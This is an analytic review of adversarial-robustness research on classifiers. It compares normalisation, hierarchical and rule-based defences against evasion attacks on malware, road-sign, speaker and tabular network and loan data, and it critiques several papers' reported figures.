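Attackers can also change a program's features without changing what the program does. For example, several Windows libraries provide the C function memcpy, which copies data in memory, and a malware author can switch from one library's version to another's. A defender can keep this switch from affecting the features by recording only that the program calls memcpy, not which library supplies it.

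Wang and colleagues call the general method "normalize-and-predict". The defender lists the transformations an attacker can make and groups the inputs into the clusters described earlier. The defender then chooses one member of each cluster as its standard form, trains the classifier only on standard forms, and converts every new input to its standard form before classifying it. An attacker who uses only the listed transformations cannot leave the cluster, so the altered input has the same standard form as the original and gets the same label, however many features the attacker has changed. The defender doesn't need to recover the original input.

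This can lower accuracy, because the classifier must give the whole cluster one label. But it doesn't lower robust accuracy if the attacker can undo every transformation, because the attacker can then turn any member of a cluster into any other. If a classifier gives two members different labels, the attacker can always move an input to a member with the wrong label, so the classifier's robust accuracy on that cluster is already zero.

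Normalisation can fall well short of the best robust accuracy when transformations are one-way. Suppose an attacker can turn an input x into either z₁ or z₂ but can't reverse either change, and all three inputs have different true labels. If x makes up 2 per cent of the data and z₁ and z₂ make up 49 per cent each, the best robust classifier labels z₁ and z₂ correctly but fails on x under attack, for a robust accuracy of 98 per cent. Normalisation puts all three in one cluster and so gives them the same label, which limits its robust accuracy to 49 per cent.

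Wang and colleagues therefore recommend standard forms for the reversible transformations and adversarial training for the rest. This also reduces computation, because adversarial training has to search for the most damaging chain of transformations. They prove that this search is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as the NP-hard search within a norm ball.

They tested the combination on Windows programs described by which of 22,761 system functions they call. The attacker could add unnecessary calls, which is a one-way transformation because removing the program's own calls might break it, or substitute one call for another from a list of nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions. The attacker knew the whole system, including the defence:

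| Detector | Unaltered malware missed | Attacked malware missed | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training against added calls | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training against both changes | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Standard forms for substitutions, adversarial training against added calls | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

*Robust Learning Against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work, reports that the method beats adversarial training "by a wide margin". In the earlier experiment, most of the gap came from one attack that was too slow to use in adversarial training. The standard forms blocked its substitutions even though the detector hadn't been trained on that attack.

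The attacker in this experiment substituted only functions on the defender's list, which the researchers compiled with expert knowledge. A real attacker who finds an equivalence missing from the list can move the program to a different cluster, where the guarantee no longer applies. All four detectors also flagged at least a tenth of harmless programs, far too many for most users.

Wang and colleagues obtained a smaller gain on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker could add noise of up to 4/255 and then shift the hue of the whole image. They put each image in standard form by shifting its hue until the top-left pixel had a fixed value. Combining this with adversarial training against the noise gave a robust accuracy of 54.9 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for adversarial training against both the noise and the hue shift. Natural accuracy was about 73 per cent in each case.

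The guarantee in this experiment covers only hue shifts. If the top-left pixel is almost grey, a tiny amount of noise can change its hue completely. An attacker who adds that noise makes the system shift the colours of the entire image before classifying it, so the result differs from the original image's standard form. Wang and colleagues used only three steps to choose the noise in their attack, and a more thorough search might have exploited this weakness.

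## What happened when road-sign and speaker classifiers enforced invariants?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues built hierarchical classifiers that enforce the label-group rule and tested them on road signs, voices and two standard image collections. In each, a root classifier finds the input's label group, and a leaf classifier then chooses a label from that group.

### From a sign's shape to its label

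The road-sign system distinguishes 43 kinds of German sign. The LiDAR shape check described earlier is the root, and the leaves classify the camera image. A circular shape narrows the choice from 43 labels to 23. The octagon, diamond and upside-down triangle each match only one sign, so the root alone determines the label and no leaf is needed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give these signs an infinite certified radius. That radius covers only changes to the camera image, because the system identifies these signs, including the stop sign, entirely from the LiDAR.

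GTSRB has 51,840 cropped photographs of signs but no LiDAR scans, so it can test the leaves only on signs whose group the experimenter already knows. KITTI has both camera images and LiDAR scans, recorded from a car in Karlsruhe over five days. The researchers extracted 3,138 signs with matching scans from it. In the revised paper, the root identified the shape correctly 98.01 per cent of the time. When it gets the shape wrong, it sends the sign to a leaf that cannot produce the correct label, so the whole system's accuracy on such signs cannot exceed 98.01 per cent.

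A correct root can also fix mistakes. For example, an ordinary classifier might give a triangular warning sign a probability of 0.5 of being a speed limit and 0.4 of being the correct warning. Once the root rules out circular signs, including speed limits, the correct warning has the highest remaining probability.

In the speaker system, the root is the gender classifier, and each leaf chooses among the speakers of one gender.

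### Why the weakest stage sets the limit

Suppose the root and the leaf both take x as input. No change smaller than R₁ can alter the root's output, and no change smaller than R₂ can alter the output of the leaf that x reaches. A change smaller than both therefore leaves the group, the leaf and the label the same, so the whole system has a certified radius of at least min(R₁, R₂).

The same rule holds exactly for the smallest successful change. If the root is easier to fool than the leaf, the attacker fools the root, and the final label must change because no two groups share a label. If the leaf is easier to fool, the attacker changes the leaf's output but not the root's. Only the leaf that x reaches matters, so the minimum over all the leaves, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues use, is safe but more pessimistic than necessary.

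A hierarchy can therefore be less robust than the classifier it replaces. If the original classifier has a radius of 1, a hierarchy whose root has a radius of 0.5 gives half the protection, even if its leaf has a radius of 2.

The minimum of R₁ and R₂ has no clear meaning when there are two sensors, because R₁ limits changes in depth and R₂ limits changes in pixel values. The guarantee then holds as long as the attacker's changes to the scan stay within R₁ and those to the image stay within R₂. Chandrasekaran and colleagues exclude attacks on the LiDAR, so they report the leaf's radius as the radius of the road-sign system.

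### A certified radius from random noise

To measure those radii, they used randomized smoothing, a method that turns any classifier into one with a certified radius under ℓ2. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee in the form used here. The method makes many copies of the input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, and labels each copy with the original classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

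Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No ℓ2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance s moves the cloud of noisy copies by s. If the leading label has a share pA of the original cloud, it loses the most when the base classifier gives it a region with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ). Similarly, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). These bounds are equal when s = R, so the leading label stays ahead for any smaller move.

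Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. They then set pB to 1 − pA, its largest possible value, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA).

This procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the experimenter can conclude only that pA is at least 0.99993. A larger σ raises this limit but also makes the copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49 per cent. With σ = 1, it labelled 44 per cent correctly and had a certified radius of at least 3 on 12 per cent.

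### What happens to the radius when labels disappear

A leaf considers fewer labels than the original classifier, and its radius can grow if the original runner-up is no longer among them. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier gives 60 per cent of the noisy copies of a triangular sign the correct label. It gives 30 per cent a circular sign's label, 8 per cent a second triangular label and 2 per cent a third. There are several ways to calculate the radius once the root has ruled out circular signs:

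| Calculation | Leading share | Runner-up's share | Radius | Does the theorem support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Drop the circular label | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Drop it and rescale the other shares to sum to one | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.57 | No |
| Give each noisy copy its most probable triangular label | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.08 | 0.14 to 0.67 | Yes |

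Dropping the circular label is valid because the proof compares the leading label with each rival separately, so ignoring one rival doesn't affect the other comparisons.

Rescaling divides the shares of the leading label and its rival by the same number, so it never changes which is larger. The leaf therefore gives the same answer as before, and its true robustness cannot have improved. Suppose that, in a worst-case base classifier, the correct label covers a region on one side that holds 60 per cent of the cloud, the second triangular label covers a region on the opposite side that holds 8 per cent, and the other labels lie between them. If the attacker moves the sign by 0.5 towards the second label, the correct label's share falls to 23 per cent and its rival's rises to 34 per cent. The leaf's answer has then changed at a distance of 0.5, although the rescaled calculation put the safe distance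 at 0.57.

The last calculation in the table changes the base classifier so that it gives every noisy copy the most probable triangular label, including the 30 per cent of copies it first labelled circular. The theorem applies to the new base classifier, but the radius depends on which labels the relabelled copies receive. The radius is 0.67 if they all receive the correct label and 0.14 if they all receive its main rival, which is less than it was before the root ruled out any labels.

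Chandrasekaran and colleagues discard the estimates for labels outside the group and "renormalize" the rest. They argue that this rescaling widens the margin more than dropping the runner-up does. Their certificates are therefore too large wherever rescaling had any effect. However, they observe that the discarded estimates were often zero, in which case rescaling changes nothing, so the error may be small for most signs.

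If pB is set to 1 − pA as a shortcut, the radius in the example is 0.13 whether or not the circular label is dropped, because pA is 0.6 either way. To measure the benefit of fewer labels, an experimenter has to estimate the runner-up's share separately or relabel the noisy copies.

### Results for road signs

In the revised paper, the average radius for triangular signs at σ = 0.25 rose from 1.107 to 1.127, a gain of 1.8 per cent. Both averages exceed 0.95, the largest radius that can be certified at that σ with 99.9 per cent confidence from 100,000 noisy copies of a sign. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 100,000 copies in the first version of their experiments. Certifying a radius of 1.107 with the same confidence would take about 1.45 million copies, all classified with the same label. Unless the revision used far more copies, the averages are probably estimates without the usual statistical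 guarantee. Comparing them may still be informative, but neither can be taken as a proven radius.

The first version, from May 2019, also followed KITTI signs through the whole system, from LiDAR scan to final label. The accuracy in this table is the share of unaltered signs that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly:

| Signs | σ | Gain in average radius | Accuracy, original classifier | Accuracy, hierarchy |
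|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.25 | 18.8% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Circular | 0.5 | 19.1% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Circular | 1 | 11.6% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Triangular | 0.25 | 27.2% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Triangular | 0.5 | 1.9% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Triangular | 1 | 18.2% | 37.8% | 42.9% |

The gains for triangular signs follow no clear pattern as σ rises, and the circular results come from only 176 signs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute the small differences in accuracy to random sampling. Root errors probably also caused some of the losses, because a leaf that only discards impossible labels cannot lose accuracy when the root is right.

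They also compared discarding labels with training a new leaf from scratch on one group. On GTSRB at σ = 0.25, retraining raised accuracy from 82.6 to 88.6 per cent for circular signs and from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent for triangular ones. But a retrained leaf may rank the labels differently, and for some signs its runner-up label scored higher than the original classifier's, which shrank the radius for those signs. The revised road-sign experiments therefore used the original classifier and discarded labels.

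### How a gain of 60 per cent became 2 per cent

The first version reported an average robustness gain of 60 per cent for triangular signs. It also used the car's location as a second invariant. A map can show that a stretch of road has speed-limit signs but no stop signs, and this further narrowed the set of possible circular signs. The reported gain for speed-limit signs was over 80 per cent.

The revision moved some of the larger gains to an appendix and attributed them to sample size, since the appendix covers about 200 signs and the main results cover about 3,000. Sample size doesn't fully explain the larger gains, because a small random sample makes an average less reliable but is as likely to make it too low as too high. The first version also described its test as covering more than 1,000 signs in each group.

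The method of averaging may account for more of the difference. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues plotted circular signs individually, the radius of a few grew almost sevenfold after they discarded labels, while most barely changed. Suppose nine signs keep a radius of 1.2 and a tenth sign's radius grows from 0.04 to 0.28, a 600 per cent increase. The average of the ten percentage increases is 60 per cent, but the average radius rises only 2.2 per cent, from 1.084 to 1.108. If the first version averaged percentages and the revision compared average radii, both figures could describe similar data.

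The average radius is the better summary here. The tenth sign's gain protects it only against attackers with budgets between 0.04 and 0.28, and the other nine signs are no safer than before.

Most signs gain little robustness because the label the classifier originally ranked second usually satisfies the invariant too. A 50 km/h sign looks more like an 80 km/h sign than like a warning triangle, so knowing that it is circular mostly rules out labels that were already unlikely. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give this reason in their appendix for the smaller gains among circular signs. They conclude that a designer should look for invariants that separate a label from the labels most similar to it. Location did this better than shape because it ruled out other circular signs.

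### Results for speakers

The largest gains in the revised paper came from LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. Compared with one classifier for all speakers, the leaves had an average radius 1.92 times as large for men and 2.07 times for women.

These figures describe only the leaves. The root, which classifies gender, and the leaf both classify the same recording, so the system's radius is the smaller of their two radii. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give no certified radius for the root, so the doubling is not guaranteed for the whole system. If the original classifier's radius is 1, a root with a radius of 3 would preserve the whole gain for both groups. A root with a radius of 1.3 would limit the gain to 30 per cent, and one with a radius of 0.8 would make the new system less robust than the old one.

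The root may well be the stronger stage, since telling two groups apart is usually easier than identifying one speaker among many. But a certificate has to prove this for each recording, not just on average, because a recording with a robust leaf and a fragile root is only as robust as the root. Some average radii for speakers exceed the ceiling for 100,000 noisy copies, as the road-sign averages do.

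### Groups learned from a classifier's mistakes

CIFAR-10 photographs come with no second sensor reading and no obvious physical rule, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues grouped the labels by tabulating the mistakes of an adversarially trained network. The network mostly confused aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries with one another, and animals with other animals. The root classifier therefore separates non-living from living things, and the leaf classifiers choose among four and six labels respectively.

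They trained each part with YOPO, a fast form of adversarial training, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255 under ℓ∞:

| Classifier | Labels | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2 | 96.57% | 84.25% |
| Non-living leaf | 4 | 93.48% | 69.04% |
| Living leaf | 6 | 80.72% | 40.78% |
| Single classifier | 10 | 83.68% | 38.77% |

The complete hierarchy had a robust accuracy of 45.46 per cent, compared with 38.77 per cent for the single classifier. Much of this 6.7-point gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the published benchmark for that kind of classifier was 44.72 per cent, which is 0.7 points below the hierarchy.

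The hierarchy's robust accuracy depends on how often the root and leaves fail on the same images, as well as on their separate accuracies. The ten classes are equally common, so the leaves together classify 52.1 per cent of attacked images correctly when the group is known. The attacker fools the root on 15.75 per cent of images. If the leaves also fail on all of those images, robust accuracy can stay at 52.1 per cent. If the leaves would have classified them all correctly, it falls to 36.3 per cent, which is below the single classifier's. The reported figure is close to the 43.9 per cent we would expect if root and leaf failures were independent.

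On MNIST digits, the same method lowered robust accuracy from 87.13 to 84.72 per cent. But an appendix lists a different MNIST baseline, 82.35 per cent, and against that the hierarchy would have gained 2.4 points. The MNIST experiment is therefore not firm evidence that the hierarchy helps or hurts robustness.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained new CIFAR-10 leaves with randomized smoothing. The average radius rose by 7 to 22 per cent, depending on the group and on σ, and accuracy rose by 2.6 to 11.1 percentage points. For non-living objects at σ = 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.927 to 1.094 and accuracy from 79.6 to 85.9 per cent. All these averages are below the sampling ceiling. But the root was still the adversarially trained network, which has no certified radius, so these results also apply only to the leaves.

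### Rules that carry weight but can be overruled

In a hierarchy, one wrong answer from the root makes the correct label impossible. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a system, KEMLP, in which each piece of knowledge adds evidence but none has a veto. It surrounds a main sign classifier with auxiliary models that detect colours, shapes and contents such as lettering, and connects them to the final answer through two kinds of rule:

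- **Permissive rules** state that a detection is sufficient for a label. If an image contains the word "STOP", it shows a stop sign.
- **Preventative rules** state that a detection is necessary for a label. If an image shows a stop sign, it contains an octagon.

KEMLP learns a weight from data for the main model and for each rule. For each possible answer, it adds the weights of the rules that the answer satisfies, plus the main model's weight if the main model predicts that answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of this sum.

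Suppose stickers make the main model miss a stop sign, while the other detectors still find the word and the octagon. The main model has a weight of 2 and each rule a weight of 3. The answer "stop sign" scores 6 because it satisfies both rules. The answer "not a stop sign" scores 5 because it matches the main model's output and satisfies the octagon rule, which excludes only stop signs without octagons, but breaks the lettering rule. KEMLP answers "stop sign" with a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent.

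The octagon rule made no difference in this example. It helps against the opposite attack, where the main model falsely detects a stop sign. In countries such as Germany, where only the stop sign has eight sides, a designer can add the permissive rule that an octagon implies a stop sign.

Gürel and colleagues prove that many mediocre detectors can make up for a main model that fails under every attack. Suppose there are n rules of each kind. Let α be the probability that an auxiliary model gives the evidence it should, and β the probability that it gives that evidence when it should not. If the main model is always right on unaltered inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, the system's average accuracy over the two is at least

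1 − exp(−2n(α − β)²).

With α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and five rules of each kind, this is 97 per cent. The result assumes that the auxiliary models make independent errors and work equally well on attacked inputs. Both assumptions are doubtful when every detector reads the same camera image, because an attacker can choose one change that misleads several of them.

The experiments used 12 kinds of sign. For physical attacks, which put stickers on stop signs, the results were:

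| Main model | Robust accuracy alone | Robust accuracy with rules | Natural accuracy alone | Natural accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 37.5% | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Trained against small patches | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, which suggests that the test used only 40 images. The results for ℓ∞ attacks came from a larger test. The rules raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy from 43.1 to 71.8 per cent against perturbations of up to 8/255, and from 3.6 to 26.1 per cent against perturbations of up to 32/255. Natural accuracy fell from 99.4 to 98.3 per cent.

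The white-box attacker in these experiments knew and attacked only the main model. Gürel and colleagues also tested attackers who trained and attacked an imitation of the whole system, but such attacks are usually weaker than those that use the real system's gradients. An adaptive attack would try to fool the detectors along with the main model. The gain from 5 to 87.5 per cent is therefore good evidence of robustness against attackers who do not know about the rules, but much weaker evidence of robustness against those who do.

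### Recognising an object by its parts

Other researchers used knowledge about the parts of objects instead of rules about whole signs. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduced ROCK, which divides the picture into parts, such as a head or a wheel, and scores each part separately. A judgement block then checks the parts against commonsense rules about how they fit together and identifies the object. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that ROCK was significantly more robust to several kinds of attack than conventional defences were.

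Sitawarin and colleagues, in *Part-based models improve adversarial robustness*, let the model learn how parts indicate objects. One network marks the parts in the image, and a very small classifier labels the object from the marked parts. *Feature Averaging* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation of why detailed labels can help. Ordinary training tends to produce neurons that each respond to a mixture of features, which an attacker can exploit by combining features from several classes. Training on labels for the individual features makes the network more likely to keep them separate. In the paper's experiments, finer labels also improved robustness.

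In both designs, the network finds the parts in the same image that the attacker has altered, so the defender has no independent evidence. An attacker may be able to make the network detect a beak on a dog. In this respect, part-based models resemble the speaker system more than the LiDAR system. They can only protect the classifier if parts are harder to fake than whole objects.

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), which supplies part labels for training image models, gives reasons for caution about the earlier results. Both designs had succeeded only on small collections of objects that divide neatly into parts, because larger collections lacked the necessary labels. The two-stage models also need many extra parameters to classify an image, so an ordinary network of the same size would be a fairer comparison. In addition, one of ROCK's steps is not differentiable. PGD and similar attacks rely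 on gradients, so they can miss changes that would fool the system, and ROCK may be less robust than its test results suggest.

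## How much protection do the rules of network, financial and text data give?

Network records, loan applications and written sentences obey rules even when no defender imposes them. A UDP flow has no TCP flags, a debt-to-income ratio equals the debt divided by the income, and a sentence follows a grammar. Researchers have found that such rules hinder attackers anywhere from almost completely to hardly at all, sometimes for the same classifier. Much of this disagreement arises because some attacks are better at searching the inputs that the rules allow.

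### Learning rules from genuine records

Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) learned the rules with Leslie Valiant's 1984 algorithm, which deletes every candidate rule that a genuine record breaks.

Suppose each record has two features, x₁ and x₂, which can be true or false. There are four candidate rules, and each forbids one combination:

| Candidate rule | Combination it forbids |
|---|---|
| x₁ is true or x₂ is true | Both false |
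| x₁ is true or x₂ is false | x₁ false, x₂ true |
| x₁ is false or x₂ is true | x₁ true, x₂ false |
| x₁ is false or x₂ is false | Both true |

If the first genuine record has both features false, the algorithm deletes the first rule. If the next has both true, it deletes the last. The two remaining rules together require x₁ and x₂ to be equal. If a third record has x₁ true and x₂ false, the algorithm deletes another rule, and the one left forbids only the combination of x₁ false and x₂ true.

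In this small case, the algorithm permits exactly the combinations in its data. When features have more than two values, the researcher can choose how strict the rules should be. Suppose the first feature can be A, B, C or D, the second can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the genuine records are A4, B4, C4 and D1. The strictest rules permit only those four of the 16 combinations. To get the most permissive set, the researcher considers only rules that name one value of each feature, such as "the first is A or the second is 2". The only such rule that holds for all four records is "the first is D or the second is 4". It permits seven combinations, the four in the records plus D2, D3 and D4.

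Sheatsley and colleagues chose the most permissive rules, which they call the worst case because these leave the attacker the most room. They are the worst case only among the rule sets that the method can learn. When the rules were learned from the training records alone, 1.7 per cent of the genuine network records in the test set broke them, as did 0.45 per cent of the genuine records in a second data set, on phishing. An attacker could also use the combinations of values in these records, so the real worst case is somewhat worse.

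The network data came from NSL-KDD, a collection of traffic records that are either benign or belong to one of four classes of attack. The phishing data described 5,000 fraudulent web pages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The time needed to learn rules rises exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 and kept ten features of the phishing pages. The cut to NSL-KDD lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77 to 70 per cent. The algorithm found 5,330 rules for the network records and 1,995 for the phishing pages.

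Some of these rules follow from how network protocols work. For example, a connection that the other side rejects at the outset carries no data. But one pattern came almost entirely from probe attacks, in which an intruder looks for available services. No protocol enforces that pattern, so a real attacker could break it.

### Repairing attacks that break the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues then attacked both classifiers with PGD, which ignores the rules. After more than ten steps, at least 60 per cent of the altered records in each data set broke a learned rule, and the rate peaked at 82 per cent. A system that checked the rules could reject every record that broke one.

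An attacker might still be able to fix them. The researchers tested this with a version of DPLL, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a logical formula. The repair works as follows:

1. For each feature of the altered record, count how many rules its current value satisfies.
2. Release the fifth of the features that satisfy the fewest rules, which is two features in either data set, and keep the rest as they are.
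3. Search for values of the released features that make the whole record obey the rules.
4. If the search succeeds, give the repaired record to the classifier. If it fails, count the original record as correctly classified.

On the phishing data, enforcing the rules in this way restored up to 34 per cent of the classifier's accuracy. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that data with such rules are naturally more robust than images.

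The figure probably overstates the protection. The solver looks for a repair that obeys the rules without checking whether the repaired record still fools the classifier, so it may undo a successful attack that a different repair would have preserved. It also failed to repair about 40 per cent of the altered phishing records. Each failure counts as a correct classification, so the failures alone could account for the whole gain.

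A second attack in the same study changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the most influence on the prediction. After ten steps, nearly 60 per cent of PGD's records broke a rule, but at most 10 per cent of this attack's records did, and the solver could repair almost all of those. PGD changes many features at once, so it has many more chances to break a rule.

### Attacks that follow the rules from the start

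A year earlier, the same group had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers trained on all 41 features of NSL-KDD and on 48 features of UNSW-NB15, a newer collection of network records. Their rules linked each flow's protocol to its other features. For example, a feature could appear with TCP if at least one training record contained both.

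The attack tries to make malicious traffic look benign. It repeatedly changes the most influential feature and then corrects anything the change made inconsistent, so the result always obeys the rules. For example, if it changes the service of a UDP flow to FTP, which runs only over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP flows cannot have. From then on, it considers only features that TCP allows.

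The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against one NSL-KDD classifier, the researchers tried to disguise 3,884 records and succeeded with at least 99 per cent of those in each class of attack. They changed only 4.2 of the classifier's 123 inputs on average. (There are more inputs than features because each possible protocol or service has an input of its own.)

Nearly all the altered records had the service changed to IRC, a chat protocol, and the number of access files increased. Records with these values were overwhelmingly benign in the data, so the classifier had learned to associate the values with benign records. In some tests, making the same change to three features of every record fooled the classifier on more than 80 per cent of the records.

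The researchers also limited the attacker to a random selection of the 41 features. The attack's success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled about 12 features, and was just under 50 per cent with five. They ran this test on the 317 records that the classifier had labelled correctly and with the most confidence.

### How both results can hold

The 2021 study mostly measured the success of attacks that ignore the rules and have a solver fix the violations afterward, while the 2020 study tested attacks that take the rules into account at every step. Rules can greatly reduce the success of the first kind of attack without hindering the second kind much.

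The rules also differed. In 2020 they only linked other features to the protocol. In 2021 there were thousands of rules among about ten features, and each feature also had to stay within the range seen in its class. The 2020 attack could make a flood of UDP packets resemble a chat session, and nobody replayed the altered traffic to check whether it was still harmful.

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this is hard to verify, and offered the experiment with random features as indirect evidence. They argued that an attack that works with most features frozen should also work when the frozen features are the ones that make the traffic harmful. But harmful features may well be the ones that the classifier relies on most, and freezing those would hinder the attacker more than freezing random ones. The 95 per cent success rate is therefore probably too high for real intrusions,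 and the 34 per cent from 2021 probably overstates the protection. The 34 per cent also came from phishing pages, which the 2020 study did not attack.

### The same rules under better attacks

A cleaner test keeps the classifier and the rules fixed and changes only the attack. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) did this with five kinds of neural network and four data sets: phishing addresses, loan applications, botnet traffic (from computers that an intruder controls remotely) and intensive-care patients. The attacker could change a record by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, and the attack failed if the result broke a rule.

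An earlier attack, CPGD, adds a penalty for broken rules to the quantity that PGD tries to increase. It rarely succeeded, and Simonetto and colleagues suspected the search. Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- It halves the step size when progress stalls, where CPGD follows a fixed schedule.
- After each step, it recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others, such as a ratio.
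- It also starts from a random point near the original, in case the original leads to a dead end.
- It carries part of each step over into the next, so that the search keeps some momentum.

They compared this with MoEvA2, the older attack that did well on loan applications in the experiment by Nishad and colleagues. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered records, keeping the ones that come closest to fooling the classifier with a small change that obeys the rules. The full attack, CAA, tries the fast CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails.

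The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of six of the 20 classifiers under each attack:

| Data and network | Unaltered | CPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
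| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnets, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

One of the two loan classifiers had almost no robustness and the other had a good deal, but a tester who used only CPGD would have concluded that the rules made both completely safe.

The botnet data have 360 rules, far more than the other three data sets, and gradient-based attacks never succeeded on them. MoEvA2 succeeded against some of the networks, and more often when it searched for longer. After 100 rounds of search, RLN still classified 94 per cent of the attacked records correctly. The accuracy of both RLN and VIME fell below 40 per cent after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. Raising the limit on the size of the change made little difference. This suggests that the rules hindered the attacker mainly by making it hard to find records that obeyed them and fooled the network,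 rather than by forcing those records farther from the original.

Two networks, TabTransformer and STG, withstood even 1,000 rounds. They may be robust. The attacker cannot change 324 of the 756 botnet features, for example, and a network that relied mainly on those would be hard to fool. But RLN also looked robust until the search became longer, so only a proof could establish that TabTransformer and STG are.

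### One change that works on many records

Most of the attacks so far compute a separate change for each record. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to every record, like the three-feature change in the 2020 study. Finding one is harder when the data must obey rules, because the same change must leave every record valid. In October 2025, Nishad and colleagues proposed finding such changes with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained optimisation.

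The method treats each rule on each record as a condition to satisfy, along with the condition that the classifier must get the record wrong. Let v be the amount by which a change δ falls short of a condition. The method charges λv + ½ρv² for it, where λ and ρ are weights specific to that condition. It then repeats these steps:

1. Adjust δ to reduce ½‖δ‖² plus all the charges.
2. Raise λ for each unmet condition by ρ times its shortfall.
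3. At intervals, increase ρ for the conditions that remain unmet, up to a fixed limit.

Suppose an attacker must lower one feature by at least 2 and wants the smallest such change. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0, the search lowers it by only 1, because the penalty for falling short is too small to force a larger change. The shortfall is 1, so λ rises to 1, and the search then lowers the feature by 1.5. The next rounds give 1.75 and 1.875, and the change approaches 2. With λ fixed at zero, the attacker would need a much larger ρ to get equally close, and large penalties can make the search unstable.

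Nishad and colleagues compared their method with UAP, which ignores the rules, and ConAML, which can handle only linear ones. They report gains in success rate over the stronger of the two of between 2.9 and 47.9 percentage points. These are the success rates on 3,000 records that the attacks had not seen before:

| Data | New method | ConAML | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
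| Network intrusion | 58.3% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Networked medical devices | 75.4% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Water treatment | 49.6% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Water distribution | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

All the attacked records were normal, so a successful attack causes a false alarm rather than hiding an intrusion. An attacker could use false alarms to make operators distrust a detector, but the table does not show how easily the same method would hide malicious traffic.

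The two water systems also had only one rule each, which the researchers learned from data. They looked for a weighted sum of the sensor readings that is close to zero in normal operation. They then required the altered readings to keep this sum below a threshold. A real plant obeys many other physical laws, and an operator who checked those too might catch more altered readings.

When Nishad and colleagues computed a separate change for each record, the length of the search affected how their method compared with MoEvA2. On the water-distribution records, their method succeeded on 25.6 per cent with a short search and MoEvA2 on only 3.8 per cent. With a longer search, the rates were 28.8 and 28.0 per cent. On loan applications, MoEvA2 was well behind with the short search but well ahead with the longer one, in which their method reached 56.6 per cent. Each step of MoEvA2 took about six times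 as long, however. Using only the short search would therefore have made the rules look far more protective against MoEvA2 than they were.

The loan results also show that the protection rules give depends heavily on the threat model's other constraints. MoEvA2 could still fool the classifier on more than two thirds of applications under rules that almost completely stopped an attacker who had to use the same change for all of them.

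### Comparing classifiers under rules

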